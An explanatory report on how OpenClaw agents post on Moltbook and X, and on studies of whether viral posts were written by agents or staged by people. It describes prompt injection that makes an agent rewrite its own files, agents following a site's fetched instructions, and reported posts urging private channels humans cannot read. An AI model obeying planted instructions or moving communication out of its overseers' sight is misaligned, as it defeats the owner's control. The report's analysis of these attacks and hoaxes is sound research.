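# AI Agents on Social Platforms and Inauthentic Narratives About AI

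## How AI agents post online and what can be false about a post

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and take actions over many steps. It can search the web, answer email, write code or post on social media. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can instruct it. For an assistant running on someone's laptop, the operator is the owner. By 2026 agents were posting in large numbers on platforms built for people, such as X and Reddit, and on agent-only forums, where the rules allow only agents to post, and people can watch. The largest of these forums is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026.

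Much of what agents post is about AI, such as which company's model is best, whether machines have inner lives, or whether a town should accept a data center. Readers often cannot tell where these posts came from. A person may have written a post that appears under an agent's name, and one contractor with a script may have produced posts that seem to come from many worried citizens. The way a single post is made explains much of this confusion. OpenClaw is a good system to examine because most agents on Moltbook run on it and its documentation is public.

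### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and works with whatever language model the owner connects. The model keeps nothing between sessions, but the assistant seems continuous because OpenClaw pastes a set of plain text files into the model's prompt each time. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, calls this arrangement a scaffold.

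OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists the files in an agent's workspace. SOUL.md contains the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md contains its operating rules, and USER.md describes its owner. MEMORY.md is a condensed long-term record, and each day also has a separate log. A skills folder contains instructions for particular tasks and sites.

Agents join Moltbook through that skills folder. The owner sends the agent one message with a link to the site's instruction file, SKILL.md. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reproduces the steps that follow. The agent downloads the file and three companion files, then registers an account through the site's programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the site. It sends its owner a link, and the owner claims the account by posting a tweet. The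 instructions also have the agent add an entry to its own checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, to fetch fresh instructions from Moltbook and follow them if four hours or more have passed since the last visit.

After that nobody has to ask for anything. In the design that OpenClaw used in the first half of 2026, one cycle went like this:

1. A timer inside OpenClaw, the heartbeat, goes off. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. The program sends the model a fixed text in the slot where the owner's messages normally go. The text opens "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists" and orders the model to follow that file strictly.
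2. OpenClaw loads the persona, the rules and the memory into the prompt. Heartbeat runs use the agent's main private session by default, so the model can have its owner's recent affairs in view while it reads a public forum.
3. The model works through the checklist. With a 30-minute timer and a four-hour rule, about one wake-up in eight leads to Moltbook.
4. On such a visit the agent fetches the site's current instructions and reads the feed. Other accounts' posts enter the prompt as text, alongside the owner's files.
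5. The model produces its next output, and that output is the decision. It may be a command to publish something. It may also be a fixed code word meaning that nothing needs attention, which OpenClaw discards together with any attached remark of up to 300 characters.
6. If the model wrote a posting command, the agent sends the text to the API with a secret key that identifies the account. The site shows the text under the agent's name.

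The owner may not be told when an agent posts during a heartbeat run, which is triggered by a timer. By default, OpenClaw does not send the result of a heartbeat run to any chat, and its chat history hides the wake-up prompts, though the underlying transcript can keep them. The owner therefore often has a record that could show whether a post was prompted by the timer or by an instruction, but readers of the post cannot see it.

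In later versions, ordinary scheduled jobs replace the heartbeat, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page explains, and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running. First-time setup still creates one "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default.

The cycle does not depend on the forum being for agents. X publishes its own skill file, and the actions it lists for agents include searching for posts and creating them. An agent running the same cycle on X would post among people.

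### Where a person can shape the post

The personality file is the least noticeable place for an owner to influence what an agent posts. On first run, OpenClaw instructs the agent to open SOUL.md with its owner and write down how the owner wants it to behave. The owner can edit the file at any time, and OpenClaw officially advises keeping it for "voice, stance, and style". Setting a stance there can affect many posts. If an owner writes that the agent distrusts large AI companies, the agent is likely to keep writing distrustful posts every day without being asked for any of them.

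An OpenClaw agent has a default persona even if its owner doesn't write one. The *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and later includes "Have opinions." An agent that posts about what it is becoming may be elaborating on this template. The template also includes an invitation for the agent to revise the file and tell the user when it does.

The default wording on public posting in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* has changed. An earlier version advised care with "external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)"; the current one instructs the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. Both instructions are part of a prompt, so they make careful behavior more likely but can't block a post.

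A human-prompted post is one that an agent publishes because a person told it to post or told it what to say. The person may dictate every word, or may only order a post and leave the content to the model. As an example of the latter, the philosopher Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a study of Moltbook's first twelve days, quotes a newly registered agent that said its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled. An autonomous post is one that an agent makes in its normal running, without a person asking for that post.

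The two categories are not clearly separated. If an owner adds a line to the checklist telling the agent to praise their product whenever it comes up, the posts appear on the timer, even while the owner is asleep. But a person has decided what they say, so they count as human-prompted. Posts from a persona with a mild leaning are harder to classify, and two careful people could disagree about them.

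The third route needs no model. Someone who copies the key from the agent's files can send the same request by hand, and the post will look like any other because the key identifies only the account, not who wrote the text. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz, who got into Moltbook's database soon after the launch, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

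People other than owners can also influence what agents post. Lewis points out that an attacker can get an agent to rewrite its files through prompt injection, which means planting text where the agent will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. Whoever runs Moltbook can influence agents more easily, because they fetch and follow the site's instructions every few hours. Willison worried about what would happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone compromised the site. Ordinarily, the instructions have a milder influence. They suggest topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today", which is one reason to expect so many posts about owners. Nagli had also gained write access to the whole site and could edit any existing post, so for a time the text under an agent's name might not have been what the agent sent.

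### Bots, coordination and inauthentic narratives

A social bot is an account on a social platform run wholly or partly by software. The term doesn't imply deceit. An account that automatically posts earthquake alerts is a bot, and so is an OpenClaw agent on X whose profile names its owner.

Coordinated inauthentic behavior means accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. It requires no software beyond a browser. An office of paid staff who each run ten false identities fits the definition. Platforms and AI providers use the concept when they remove such networks, and their public reports on these removals provide much of the evidence about covert campaigns.

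An inauthentic narrative is a story that spreads under a false impression of who is behind it, how many they are, or how independently they act. The story itself may be true or false. The term covers machines that pass for people, but it also covers people who pass for machines, as can happen on an agent-only forum. Readers then wrongly believe that software did something unprompted. For example, a person with an API key could post a manifesto as a prank, and readers could mistake it for a remarkable event in which an agent wrote one without being asked.

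### Four questions to ask of a post

Four separate things can be misleading about a post, and each has its own question:

- Who wrote the words?
- On whose behalf?
- How many independent parties stand behind it?
- Is what it says true?

People often confuse whether a post's claim is true with who wrote or paid for the post. Someone may reply "that's a bot" as though that proved the claim false, or confirm that the claim is true and stop asking who paid for it.

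An agent's post is rarely the work of only a model or only a person. In the OpenClaw cycle, a model writes the sentences in response to other users' posts, but it follows a persona written by the owner or the template's authors. A useful account of authorship specifies whether a person chose the topic, the stance or the wording, or only installed the agent. An "AI-generated" label partly answers the question of authorship but doesn't address the other three questions.

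An agent posts on behalf of whoever's interests the post serves, which may be its operator or the operator's employer or client. Readers can seldom tell which from the text, since paid and unpaid enthusiasts can publish identical sentences. Payment and account records are better evidence, but outsiders rarely have them.

Agents make the biggest difference when counting independent parties, because one owner can run many accounts. Moltbook's own counter showed more than 1.6 million registered agents in early February 2026, but Fortune reported that researchers at Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, or about 94 agents per owner. That average is misleading because Nagli said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those, the rest average roughly 35 per owner. Neither figure describes a typical owner, but both show that the number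 of registered agents can't be treated as the number of separate parties on the site.

The same doubt about who is posting arises in small exchanges. Lewis describes a site that imitates an academic preprint server, where an agent calling itself JiroWatanabe published papers on machine memory and identity. Other papers there responded to its ideas. Lewis decided not to use the exchange as a case study because the respondents could have been JiroWatanabe itself, helper agents it had created, or humans pretending to be agents.

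Whether the claim is true is a matter of checking it against the world, and nothing about the accounts can replace that.

### Twenty accounts praise a new model

In an invented example, a company called Larkspur releases a language model, and over one weekend twenty accounts on X post that the model fixes software bugs more reliably than the company's previous one. The accounts have different names and photographs, and each tells a short story about finally fixing a bug.

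Suppose that agents wrote nineteen of the twenty posts from a persona file describing an enthusiastic programmer, and a person typed the other. A marketing contractor paid by Larkspur runs all the accounts, so the twenty posts come from only one independent party. None of the profiles mentions the contractor or Larkspur's payments. Independent testers run both models on the same set of bugs and find that the new model fixes more of them, so the main claim is correct.

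Posts praising a model can form an inauthentic narrative even if the model really is better, and the harm is that readers give them too much weight. Suppose a reader has no opinion either way and assumes that a favorable post is twice as likely if the model is better than if it is not. One such post doubles the odds that the model is better, and twenty independent posts multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 20, or about a million. But if one contractor is behind all twenty, they amount to at most one independent report, which would only double the odds. If the contractor would have posted the praise however the model performed, the factor is one, and the posts should not change the reader's mind at all. Nobody reads a feed this precisely, but a reader who thinks "everyone is saying it" is making a rough version of this calculation and wrongly counting the posts as independent, so even if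 the resulting belief is true, the reader reached it by luck.

Suppose instead that twenty programmers who have never met try the model, and all misread the same line in the release notes. Each posts, unpaid and in their own words, that the model permanently learns from every user's corrections. The claim is false, but the programmers believe it, speak for themselves and hide nothing. The right remedy is a correction, and removing their accounts as a covert network would be a mistake. The posts are still far weaker evidence than twenty separate observations would be, because they all repeat an error that came from one badly written line.

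Agents produce a version of this that has no close human equivalent. Say the twenty accounts belong to twenty owners who don't know each other, and each owner runs OpenClaw with the default personality and the same language model. The agents post on timers, and without being prompted they publish similar praise of Larkspur's release. No contractor or concealed link connects the accounts, so the case falls outside coordinated inauthentic behavior. Yet all twenty opinions come from the same model and the same template, which includes an instruction to have opinions. Readers can discount the agreement if the profiles disclose this. Those who take the posts for twenty separate judgments have a false impression of how independently the accounts act, even though no owner intended to create one.

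## Moltbook's viral posts and the dispute over who wrote them

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, wanted his OpenClaw agent to do more than manage to-do lists and answer email, so he told it to build a social network for bots. The site looked like Reddit, with upvotes, comment threads and topic pages called submolts. About a week later, Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026) reported more than a million agents, 185,000 posts and 1.4 million comments.

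Much of the writing on Moltbook read like the eager, generic prose common on LinkedIn. The posts that people shared as screenshots on X were stranger. One agent wrote that it could not tell whether it was experiencing something or only simulating the experience. Another announced a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, and said the Church of Molt was open with 63 prophet seats remaining. Some posts proposed a secret language or private channels that humans could not read, and others were manifestos calling humanity obsolete. One popular post, "the humans are screenshotting us", said the agents were not scary and were "just building".

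Alarm spread quickly. Reason (2026), in an article doubting the panic, quoted a New York Post headline that read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall." Daily Dot reported that Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" means a period of extremely fast AI improvement.) He attached screenshots of a posted request for private spaces where humans could not watch.

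Karpathy soon retreated from his claim. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the site a dumpster fire and advising people not to run such agents on their own computers. He also conceded that people had prompted or faked a lot of the posts to turn attention into advertising revenue. But he still maintained that nobody had ever seen this many language-model agents connected through one shared forum, each with its own data, tools and instructions.

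A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside Moltbook and rose more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise accelerated after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account. Anyone holding the token had a financial reason to share screenshots of the most astonishing posts, regardless of who had written them.

### What the first checks found

On January 31, 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of Moltbook's agents and post whatever they liked. Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw, and Wiz found it independently. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's pages contained a key to its database. This is normal, because access rules in the database usually limit what such a key can open, but Moltbook had not set up those rules. Anyone who found the key could read every agent's secret credentials and 35,000 email addresses,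 and could rewrite any post on the site.

According to Wiz's timeline, Moltbook blocked that write access at 00:44 UTC on February 1. The religion, the first manifestos and the first posts on consciousness all appeared before then. Wiz altered one post as a test, and nobody has shown that others altered any, but the public record of those days is less secure than it looks in screenshots.

Moltbook's database listed only about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, so Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes who held the accounts, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts. One person can own dozens of agents that post on timers while the owner does something else, and many registered agents never posted.

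Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, posed as a bot on Moltbook without exploiting a security hole. With some help from ChatGPT, he copied the commands that agents use and posted by hand. A user on X published screenshots showing how they had directed their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", and claimed that humans were posting everything on Moltbook through the back end. The screenshots, which Daily Dot reproduced, support only the much narrower claim that a person could stage such a post and that at least one did.

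Harlan Stewart investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, so he had no obvious motive to play down a machine conspiracy. He linked two of the screenshots to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed "a post that doesn't exist", he wrote on X in a message quoted by 9to5Mac. Reason reported that one of the two real posts, which urged agents to create their own language, came from a bot whose owner was selling an app for messages between AIs.

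The screenshot of the missing post is the simplest case because it doesn't reflect any agent's behavior. Stewart's tracing shows whose interests the other two posts served, but not who wrote them. An owner building a messaging app has probably told their agent about it, and an agent with that information in its files might bring up private messaging during a scheduled run without further prompting. Stewart allowed for this when he told The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that humans seemed to have written the posts or at least directed them. He also said that AI scheming is a real concern and could become more common than it is today.

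The post that impressed Karpathy was also fake. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a human pretending to be a bot had written it.

MIT Technology Review also described even the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy", in a passage reproduced in *On Moltbook* by the security expert Schneier (2026). In the same passage, Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". If direction includes installing the agent and giving it a persona, Greyling's statement is true of every post an agent could make, so it can't help anyone tell one post from another. If direction means that a person asks for each post, the statement is wrong about OpenClaw, whose heartbeat is designed to let agents act without being asked.

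Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models learned from enormous amounts of human conversation, including Reddit threads, where people constantly suggest moving to private messages. An agent on a site built like Reddit might well suggest the same, without any plotting by agents or hoaxing by humans. In *Moltbook*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests asking whether a post corresponds to anything outside the forum. For example, if an agent complains that its human makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it actually does that work. A model can invent such a job even when no human prompted the post.

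### A test based on timing

Tracing posts one at a time is slow and reveals nothing about most of the site. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to sort accounts in bulk. Li collected all 226,938 public posts from the launch to February 10, along with 447,043 comments. The dataset had 55,932 authors, a small fraction of the 1.5 million registered agents.

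The idea comes from the heartbeat. An agent that visits Moltbook every four hours or so, and that nobody disturbs, should leave fairly even gaps between its posts. A person who tells an agent to post can do so at any moment, and that makes the gaps uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Dividing by the mean puts fast and slow posters on the same scale. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the CoV is about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also have a mean of 4, but their CoV is about 1.3.

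Li used posts and left out comments, partly because comments are often replies to whatever has just happened and partly because four accounts had flooded the site with them. To be included, an account needed at least five posts, which give four gaps between them. Only 9,838 accounts (17.6%) had that many, and Li divided them as follows.

| CoV | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
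| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Adding the rows gives the two figures that Li put in the abstract: 15.3% of these accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

Li acknowledges that nobody had a set of accounts with known histories to test the thresholds on. Arithmetic shows how the thresholds would classify an agent that runs without human intervention.

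Suppose the agent wakes every four hours, and at each waking the model publishes a post with probability *p*. Otherwise it decides that nothing is worth posting, which OpenClaw expressly allows. The number of wakings from one post to the next then follows what statisticians call a geometric distribution, with mean 1/*p* and standard deviation √(1−*p*)/*p*. Dividing one by the other gives

CoV = √(1−*p*)

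The CoV falls below 0.5 only when 1−*p* is below 0.25, so an agent counts as autonomous only if it posts more than 75% of the times it wakes. An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the time has a CoV of 0.95. Both are classed as ambiguous even though no person has intervened, and the CoV rises as the agent becomes more selective about posting.

Skipping visits can't by itself push the CoV above 1, but posting in bursts can. An agent that publishes *k* posts a few seconds apart each time it wakes has a CoV of about √(*k*−1). Two posts per burst give a CoV of about 1, on the border of the human-influenced group, and three give about 1.41, well inside it.

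Interruptions can also change how an agent is classified. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for eleven days, except for one 22-hour gap when its owner shuts the laptop, that gap raises its CoV from zero to about 0.51. The agent is then no longer autonomous by Li's definition.

Posts written by a person can also be mistaken for autonomous ones. A person can write an advertisement and have a script post it every two hours, at almost perfectly regular intervals. This may have affected the autonomous group, whose accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while a four-hour rule permits six visits a day. Posting twice per visit would make up the difference but would also make the gaps uneven. Many of these accounts were therefore probably running on some other schedule, and the timing alone can't show whether a model or a person chose what they posted.

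Li found no association between irregular timing, which may suggest that a person was behind an account, and three content markers that might suggest the same: sales talk, phrases reporting a finished task and overdone talk about being an AI. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04. A comparison with the kind of X account that owned each agent gave the same value. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different sides of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule adverts or dictate philosophy at odd hours. But the content does not support the timing labels, and Li says that the main validation has to come from somewhere else.

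### The outage in the middle of the data

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and reset every agent's credentials. When the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people actively steering their agents noticed the restart and reconnected first, while unattended agents stayed silent until their owners reconnected them. If so, the timing labels reflect a real difference between steered and unattended agents.

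But the outage also affects the calculation of the labels. Li's methods section describes removing gaps shorter than one second and mentions no exclusion for the outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the outage would have 66 gaps of four hours and one of 44 over the two weeks. The mean gap would be 308/67, or about 4.6 hours, the standard deviation about 4.85 hours, and the CoV about 1.06. Li's threshold would label this agent human-influenced despite its fixed schedule. If it posted every two hours, its CoV would be even higher, at about 1.57, because the outage would be longer relative to its usual gap.

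The gap left by the outage undermines the comparison meant to validate the test. An account that posted before the outage and came back within six hours has that long gap in its record, so it will tend to score as irregular whether or not a person was involved. An account that posted only before or only after the outage has no such gap. The early returners would therefore look more "human" than the rest even if people and timers had come back at the same rate. The baseline is also uncertain, since Li gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 36.9% in this comparison and 54.8% in the main results.

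Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In the passage about the first six hours, Li says regular agents came back late because their owners had to re-authenticate them. But in a separate analysis of three-day windows, the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% after the restart, which Li attributes to heartbeat-driven agents that "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human-operated accounts. A simpler explanation is that a window beginning after the restart leaves out the long gap before it, so regular agents look regular again. Short windows also contain fewer gaps per account, so accounts are more likely to look regular by chance.

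The paper's timestamps for the outage run from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 UTC on February 3, nearly 68 hours. A gap that long raises the four-hourly agent's CoV to about 1.6 over the same two weeks. Li writes in the introduction that the site went offline on February 1, and a start at 17:35 that day would give almost exactly 44 hours, so Li may have made a one-day error somewhere.

Correcting the date wouldn't remove the problem, though. Lewis, using another researcher's archive of the site, cites posts from February 1 and 2, including some from an agent that was last active at 00:51 UTC on February 2. Li's data include 101 comments from the four high-volume accounts on February 2. This activity falls inside the outage on either dating. Perhaps the site was only partly down, or some agents still had working credentials. If the site was mostly up, regular agents wouldn't be penalized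 for the long gap, but Li would also lose the clean break that the validation depends on.

### Where six stories began

Li then applied the labels to the themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest matching post and checked the timing of its author's posts. Li also compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart, reasoning that content that needs human effort should become less common when people have to reconnect their agents.

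| Theme | First author's CoV | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Above 1.0 | 2.53-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Above 1.0 | 2.88-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Above 1.0 | 2.48-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 0.88 | 7.22-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the site |
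| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

The paper classified a theme as human-seeded if its first author was an irregular account or if its share of posts fell by more than half. Hostility to humans met only the second criterion, falling from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. An earlier version of the paper, which Complex quotes, traced three of the six themes to irregular accounts and listed one as mixed.

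A fall in a theme's share of posts is poor evidence that humans seeded it, as the "my human" posts show. The phrase echoes one of the topics that Moltbook's instructions suggest, so Li attributes these posts to the site and not to human seeding. Yet they fell 3.93-fold, from 17.2% of posts to 4.4%, a steeper drop than for consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. Evidently a theme can fade that much for other reasons. The site's population changed, with 37,130 accounts posting for the first time after Li's initial observation period, and agents that read one another's posts may have moved on to other subjects. The argument also has an internal tension, because if human-operated accounts were the first to return, themes that depended on humans should have had an early advantage after the restart.

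The keyword search is also loose. The terms for hostility to humans include "humans are", which would match a post saying that humans are wonderful. The earliest post to contain a word isn't necessarily the one that started a trend, let alone the one people shared on X.

Li found that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the first author for only four of the six themes, and only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. If timing had nothing to do with who starts a trend, there would still be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of those four authors was in the autonomous group.

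Li also argues from style. The first consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li finds such sophistication more consistent with careful human composition. The absurd humor of the Church of Molt also seems human to Li. But language models readily produce sophisticated comparisons and mock scripture, so neither feature is strong evidence of who wrote the posts.

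Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI coding tools, and warns in a note that errors may remain. The collection of posts and the basic idea are still valuable, but the verdicts on the six themes need better evidence.

### Lewis's fast-posting agents

In a reply to Li later in 2026, Lewis accepts that strict regularity can establish that an account is automated, because no person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But she argues that irregular timing is only evidence, not proof, that a person is posting. An agent may run off schedule because another account mentioned it, because the site limited its requests and it had to retry, or because its owner's laptop shut down or the owner ran out of credit with a model provider.

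Her own evidence is how fast some accounts posted. She searched an archive of 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, with timestamps precise to fractions of a second, for accounts that published substantial text faster than anyone could type it, and used three of them as case studies.

An agent called eudaemon_0 published 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days. Nearly half of the gaps between its comments were under five seconds. It once published two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart. Ronin, which wrote mostly about practical problems such as memory files and request limits, published only 522 posts and comments, but 34 of its gaps were under one second.

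The third agent, void_watcher, published 32 of its 34 archived posts and comments within a little over eight hours, in clusters separated by long silences. A test for regularity penalizes that pattern. Some of the posts were long essays, and Lewis concedes that their timing can't show who wrote them. The replies are better evidence. About three minutes after three agents commented on its proposal for an invented language, void_watcher answered all three within 1.1 seconds, and each answer addressed what that agent had said. A person could not have prepared those answers before the comments appeared or typed them in a second.

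That is strong evidence that software composed and sent the replies, but weaker evidence that the agent acted autonomously. Three minutes is long enough for an owner to see the comments and tell the agent to answer them, and the agent could then send the whole batch at machine speed. Lewis says the patterns rule out human puppeteering, which is right if puppeteering means typing the text by hand, but a person who gave a short instruction and let the model write the replies would leave the same timestamps.

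Lewis also argues that the models in use at the time had finished training before Moltbook existed, so anything accurate that an agent wrote about the site must have reached it through its files, the feed or some other part of its prompt. This shows that the agents weren't reciting remembered text about Moltbook. But an owner's instruction is also part of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model came up with a post or the owner requested it. The owner's interests are easy to see in the case of eudaemon_0, which wrote mostly about trust between agents. Lewis notes that this closely matched its regular work of building a security tool for its user.

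Lewis's data also bear on Li's conclusion about the consciousness theme. The post that Li identifies as the first on that theme, which concerns error correction, appears from its subject and its title in Lewis's notes to be by an agent called Dominus. Li classed its author as irregular and the theme as likely human-seeded. Yet on the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A machine was clearly running the account for at least part of the evening, so irregular posting times do not rule out automation. Dominus's owner may still have asked for the error-correction post, and Lewis says that nothing in the timing of another early Dominus post, a reflection on whether it experiences anything, proves automation.

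### Staged screenshots and the missing percentage

There is good evidence, independent of Li's test, that people staged or invented some of Moltbook's most famous screenshots. One of Stewart's three posts did not exist, and the accounts behind the other two belonged to people marketing messaging apps. MIT Technology Review found that a human wrote the post Karpathy shared. These screenshots are therefore bad evidence that machines were conspiring.

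Those findings can't be extended to the whole site, because Stewart picked the most viral examples. Posts go viral because they are startling, and a person who wants attention can write a startling post on purpose, while an agent's scheduled posts about its owner's calendar will rarely spread beyond Moltbook. Fakes are therefore probably much more common among famous posts than among the other 200,000 or so, though nobody has measured the difference.

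Li's figure of 54.8% human-influenced can't fill that gap, because it covers only accounts that posted at least five times, and 82% of authors posted less than that. Of all 55,932 authors, under 10% were classified as human-influenced and under 3% as autonomous, while nearly nine in ten were not assigned to either group. The figure also describes accounts, while the question is about posts. If an owner dictates two posts and the agent writes the next fifty by itself, any single label for the account will be wrong about some of them. Even a correct label of "human-influenced" covers anything from a person typing every word to a person saying "go and post something".

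Lewis can't give a percentage either, because she chose her three agents for their unusually clear machine signatures. Stewart told Fortune that the content was probably a mix of human-written, human-guided and autonomous AI text, but he gave no proportions. O'Reilly, who had seen how easily people could get into the site, told The Verge that the extent of human scripting was nearly impossible to measure.

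A researcher could recruit a few hundred owners at random and compare their OpenClaw transcripts with the public timestamps to find out how often irregular posting means that a person stepped in. Li recommends a similar experiment, in which the researchers know in advance which agents have human prompts. Until someone runs such a test, the error rate of the 0.5 and 1.0 thresholds is unknown.

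## What agents on Moltbook say about AI

The famous screenshots are a bad sample of Moltbook, so several research groups downloaded the site's public posts in bulk. The bulk data shows what the accounts wrote about, how many wrote about each topic and whether anyone replied. It doesn't show who prompted a given post, which Li's timing test also left open.

### How much of the talk is about AI

Estimates of how much Moltbook content concerns AI identity run from 68% down to 3%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

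The high figure comes from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days. After removing duplicates, Holtz found at least one word from an identity list in 68.1% of messages. The list includes "consciousness" and "sentient", but also "think", "feel" and "being", so a comment that begins "I think" counts as identity talk. Single terms were much less common, with "consciousness" in about 6% of messages, "my human" in 9.4% and "memory" in about 10%. Some of the talk about memory was surely practical, since OpenClaw agents have memory files to maintain.

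*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) sorted 1,312,238 posts, collected from the site until March 9, into 13 topics. AI and technology was the most common topic in about 80% of the communities large enough to analyze, including the ones named "philosophy" and "security", and the travel community had no posts about travel. But the leading topic typically made up only 23% of a community's posts, because nearly every community contained nearly every topic.

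One community, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts on Moltbook in its first 40 days, and 64.1% of those were automated commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens. These commands therefore made up about 41% of all posts on the site. Any estimate of how often agents discuss a topic depends heavily on whether the researcher included them.

### Who speaks for "we agents"

The 3% figure comes from *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026), a study of how often posts are written on behalf of AI agents as a group and whether news about AI prompts such posts. The data cover 202,213 posts by 3,479 accounts from April 19 to May 3, well after the launch excitement.

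Their definition of a strong identity claim has four parts. The text must first identify with AI agents as a category, for instance by saying "we agents". It must then do at least two of the following:

- claim that agents share some circumstance or experience
- set agents apart from others, such as humans, AI labs or regulators
- say what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do

An agent that writes "we agents all forget everything between sessions" (an invented example) identifies with the group and claims a shared experience, but that isn't enough for a strong claim. Adding "and the labs that built us owe us better" would make it one. Greetings and role-play don't count.

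Cha and Kim used keyword lists to find posts about three kinds of news. A language model then discarded about half of the candidates because they didn't concern a real event. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, coded 1,706 posts against the definition. The main comparison uses 1,362 of them, including 300 ordinary posts from the same communities and days.

| Subject of the post | Posts | Strong claims | Share | Authors making one | Share by the top author |
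|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 6 | 33% |
| Law and regulation | 236 | 28 | 11.9% | 9 | 46% |
| Security threats | 465 | 20 | 4.3% | 12 | 25% |
| Benchmarks and launches | 361 | 21 | 5.8% | 8 | 29% |

Strong claims appear to be more common in posts about law and regulation than in ordinary posts, but one account wrote 13 of the 28 claims in the legal posts. With those 13 included, the odds of a strong claim are 4.35 times as high as in ordinary posts (p = 0.0001), though the significance test treats all 236 legal posts as independent. Without them, 15 of 223 legal posts make a strong claim, or 6.7%, which is about twice the ordinary rate.

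The odds also roughly double in the paper's regressions, which adjust for factors such as post length and how much an author posts. The p-value is 0.21 after accounting for similarity between posts by the same author. A version designed for rare outcomes has a p-value of 0.11 in the paper's text, but a table lists a smaller effect and a p-value of 0.72. Legal news may well prompt agents in general to speak as a group, but this sample isn't enough to establish that.

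Only 26 of the 227 authors in the comparison made any strong claims. Two of them made 44% of all the strong claims, and the top five made 62%. Uneven posting explains some of this, since the busiest tenth of accounts wrote 78% of everything on the site. If every author had written six posts, the sample average, and each post had the same 5.7% chance of containing a strong claim, roughly 68 authors would have made at least one, far more than the actual 26. But uneven posting would lower that estimate too, so the 44% share probably overstates how unusual those two accounts are.

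Cha and Kim call such accounts frame entrepreneurs, a term from the sociology of protest for the few activists who interpret events for a movement. They concede that a handful of accounts with prompts favoring this kind of text would produce the same data. On OpenClaw, one line in an agent's personality file would be enough to prompt it this way. Many posts demanding rights for "us agents" may therefore come from a few accounts with such prompts.

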